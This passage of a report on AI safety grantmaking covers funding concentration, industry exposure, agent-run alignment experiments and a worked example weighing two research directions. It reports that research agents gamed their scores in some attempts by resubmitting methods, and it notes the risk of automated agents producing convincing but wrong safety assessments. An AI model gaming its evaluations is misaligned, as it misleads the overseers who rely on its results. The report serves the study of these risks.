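Alignment funders already use several of these designs. The Alignment Project and Open Philanthropy both spread their money widely. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through its 2025 call, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Some programmes offer small amounts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, for safety research on models with downloadable weights. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, and applicants can ask for any combination.

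At the same time, the largest grants have become more concentrated. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution is four times what it had planned to spend on the whole 2025 call. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from the same funder. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives. This funding backs people and organisations more than particular methods. An organisation can drop a failing direction, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did, so the funder doesn't have to pick the right direction at the start. But the funder depends on the judgement of a few leaders and their willingness to abandon their own ideas.

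Much of the money also depends on the AI industry. Stan links the next wave of safety funding to the stock-market listings of AI companies. In October 2026, before Anthropic went public, Austin Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on a language model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that most large safety funders are heavily exposed to such a fall. A funder who starts many small projects and plans to expand the best in two years should therefore set aside the money for that expansion now.

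### Testing directions with AI agents

The cheaper an experiment is, the less a funder needs to predict its result. AI agents now do part of the work of running experiments, and they are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help (figures from EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

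A small project of ten two-to-four-hour tasks would almost never be completed unaided if each task has a 46% chance of success. But a researcher who steps in on only about half of the tasks can still test more ideas than before.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and let agents run the whole process for one kind of alignment research. They chose ten well-known failures, such as flattering users or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and received scores on three to five benchmarks. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

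On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the score on a benchmark they had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Five agents working for two days at about $4 an hour each cost around $960, plus computing for the training runs. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

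Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with safety experience, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, luck would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement error above that method's true performance.

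Another of their results matters more for choosing directions. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. So when researchers can already measure a failure, a funder may gain little by choosing the right method in advance. It could instead pay for good benchmarks and let agents try hundreds of methods.

However, the agents explored unevenly. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did, in each case the approach that dominated the literature. Testing with agents can therefore favor approaches that are already popular in the field, although the agents did switch approaches on some failures when another worked better. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods, results in open-ended tests improved for power-seeking but worsened for flattery.

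The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases, but a more persistent agent could be harder to catch. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to others, so a funder should always keep some tests hidden.

Much alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that AI agents working on such problems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. Training removes the mistakes people notice, so the remaining ones will tend to be those people miss. Agents built on the same model may also repeat the same mistake, which would make their agreement poor evidence. Automated tests are therefore likely to improve the evidence on measurable directions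 first, and a funder could mistake this better evidence for greater merit.

### Choosing between the two directions

The funder from the beginning of this report is choosing between an interpretability technique with 400 citations and a mathematical approach to estimating rare misbehaviour with 30. They could sensibly start by writing down, for each, a result that would change their decision, because otherwise any outcome of a pilot project can look like progress.

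The test for the interpretability technique could be detecting harmful requests of a kind absent from the training data. The technique passes if it beats a linear probe on examples the researchers have never seen. It should also improve results on a second task, since it may have other uses.

Testing the mathematical approach requires a case in which the true failure rate is known. The funder could choose a small model that misbehaves on about one prompt in 100,000. Five million prompts would produce about 50 failures, enough to estimate the true rate fairly well. The researchers would get only 10,000 prompts, which would have about a 10% chance of producing any failures. They pass if their estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate and simple extrapolation does worse. Chen and colleagues list estimating very rare risks among the things that automated researchers need, because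 agents can't reduce a failure that nobody can measure. The direction may therefore be useful in a way that its 30 citations don't reflect.

Next, to compare citation counts more fairly, the funder can divide each direction's count by the average for directions in the same field with a similar age and number of papers. Suppose that average is 200 in interpretability and 30 in learning theory. An interpretability direction with 400 citations then scores 2 and a learning theory direction with 30 scores 1, so a 13-fold gap becomes a twofold one.

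The lists of citing papers are more useful than the citation counts. Someone could read all 30 papers that cite the mathematical work and a random 50 of the 400 in about 20 hours, at 15 minutes each. They would look for independent groups that had used the method, repeated its main result or found that it failed. A language model could sort the papers first, and a person could then check the ones that seem to matter.

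The funder should also ask other funders what they plan to support. Suppose it concludes that 30% of any success in interpretability would depend on its grant, compared with 60% for the mathematical approach, because others would pay for much of the interpretability work anyway.

The funder then gives both groups a small grant to run their tests, and decides beforehand how the results will count. Suppose that 15% of directions pay off, that all successes are worth the same, and that early citations correlate with payoff at 0.29. If a score of 2 is one standard deviation above average, the chance of success is about 22% for the interpretability technique and 14% for the mathematical approach. Suppose also that directions that will pay off pass their tests 70% of the time, and that the others pass 30% of the time.

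| Direction | Test result | Chance of success | Success added by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Pass | 39% | 12% |
| Interpretability | Fail | 11% | 3% |
| Rare misbehaviour | Pass | 27% | 16% |
| Rare misbehaviour | Fail | 7% | 4% |

The last column is the chance of success multiplied by the share that depends on the grant. If the mathematical approach passes its test, it should get the larger grant, whether or not the interpretability technique passes. If only the interpretability technique passes, the money should go to interpretability. If both fail, the funder should probably look for a third direction.

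Early citations don't change any of these choices. If the funder ignored them and gave both directions a 15% chance at the start, it would still rank the directions the same way in all four combinations of results. Citations would matter if the directions were otherwise evenly matched, such as when the grant made the same difference to both and both passed their tests. The citation scores would then favour interpretability.

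Citations can also help earlier, when a funder has hundreds of candidates and can't afford to test them all. Suppose expert ratings correlate with payoff at 0.4 and citations at 0.29, and their errors are unrelated. Combining the two would raise the correlation to about 0.47. The improvement would be smaller if the experts had already seen the citation counts, so the funder should collect their ratings first. It should also keep some places on the shortlist for directions that have few citations for an obvious reason.
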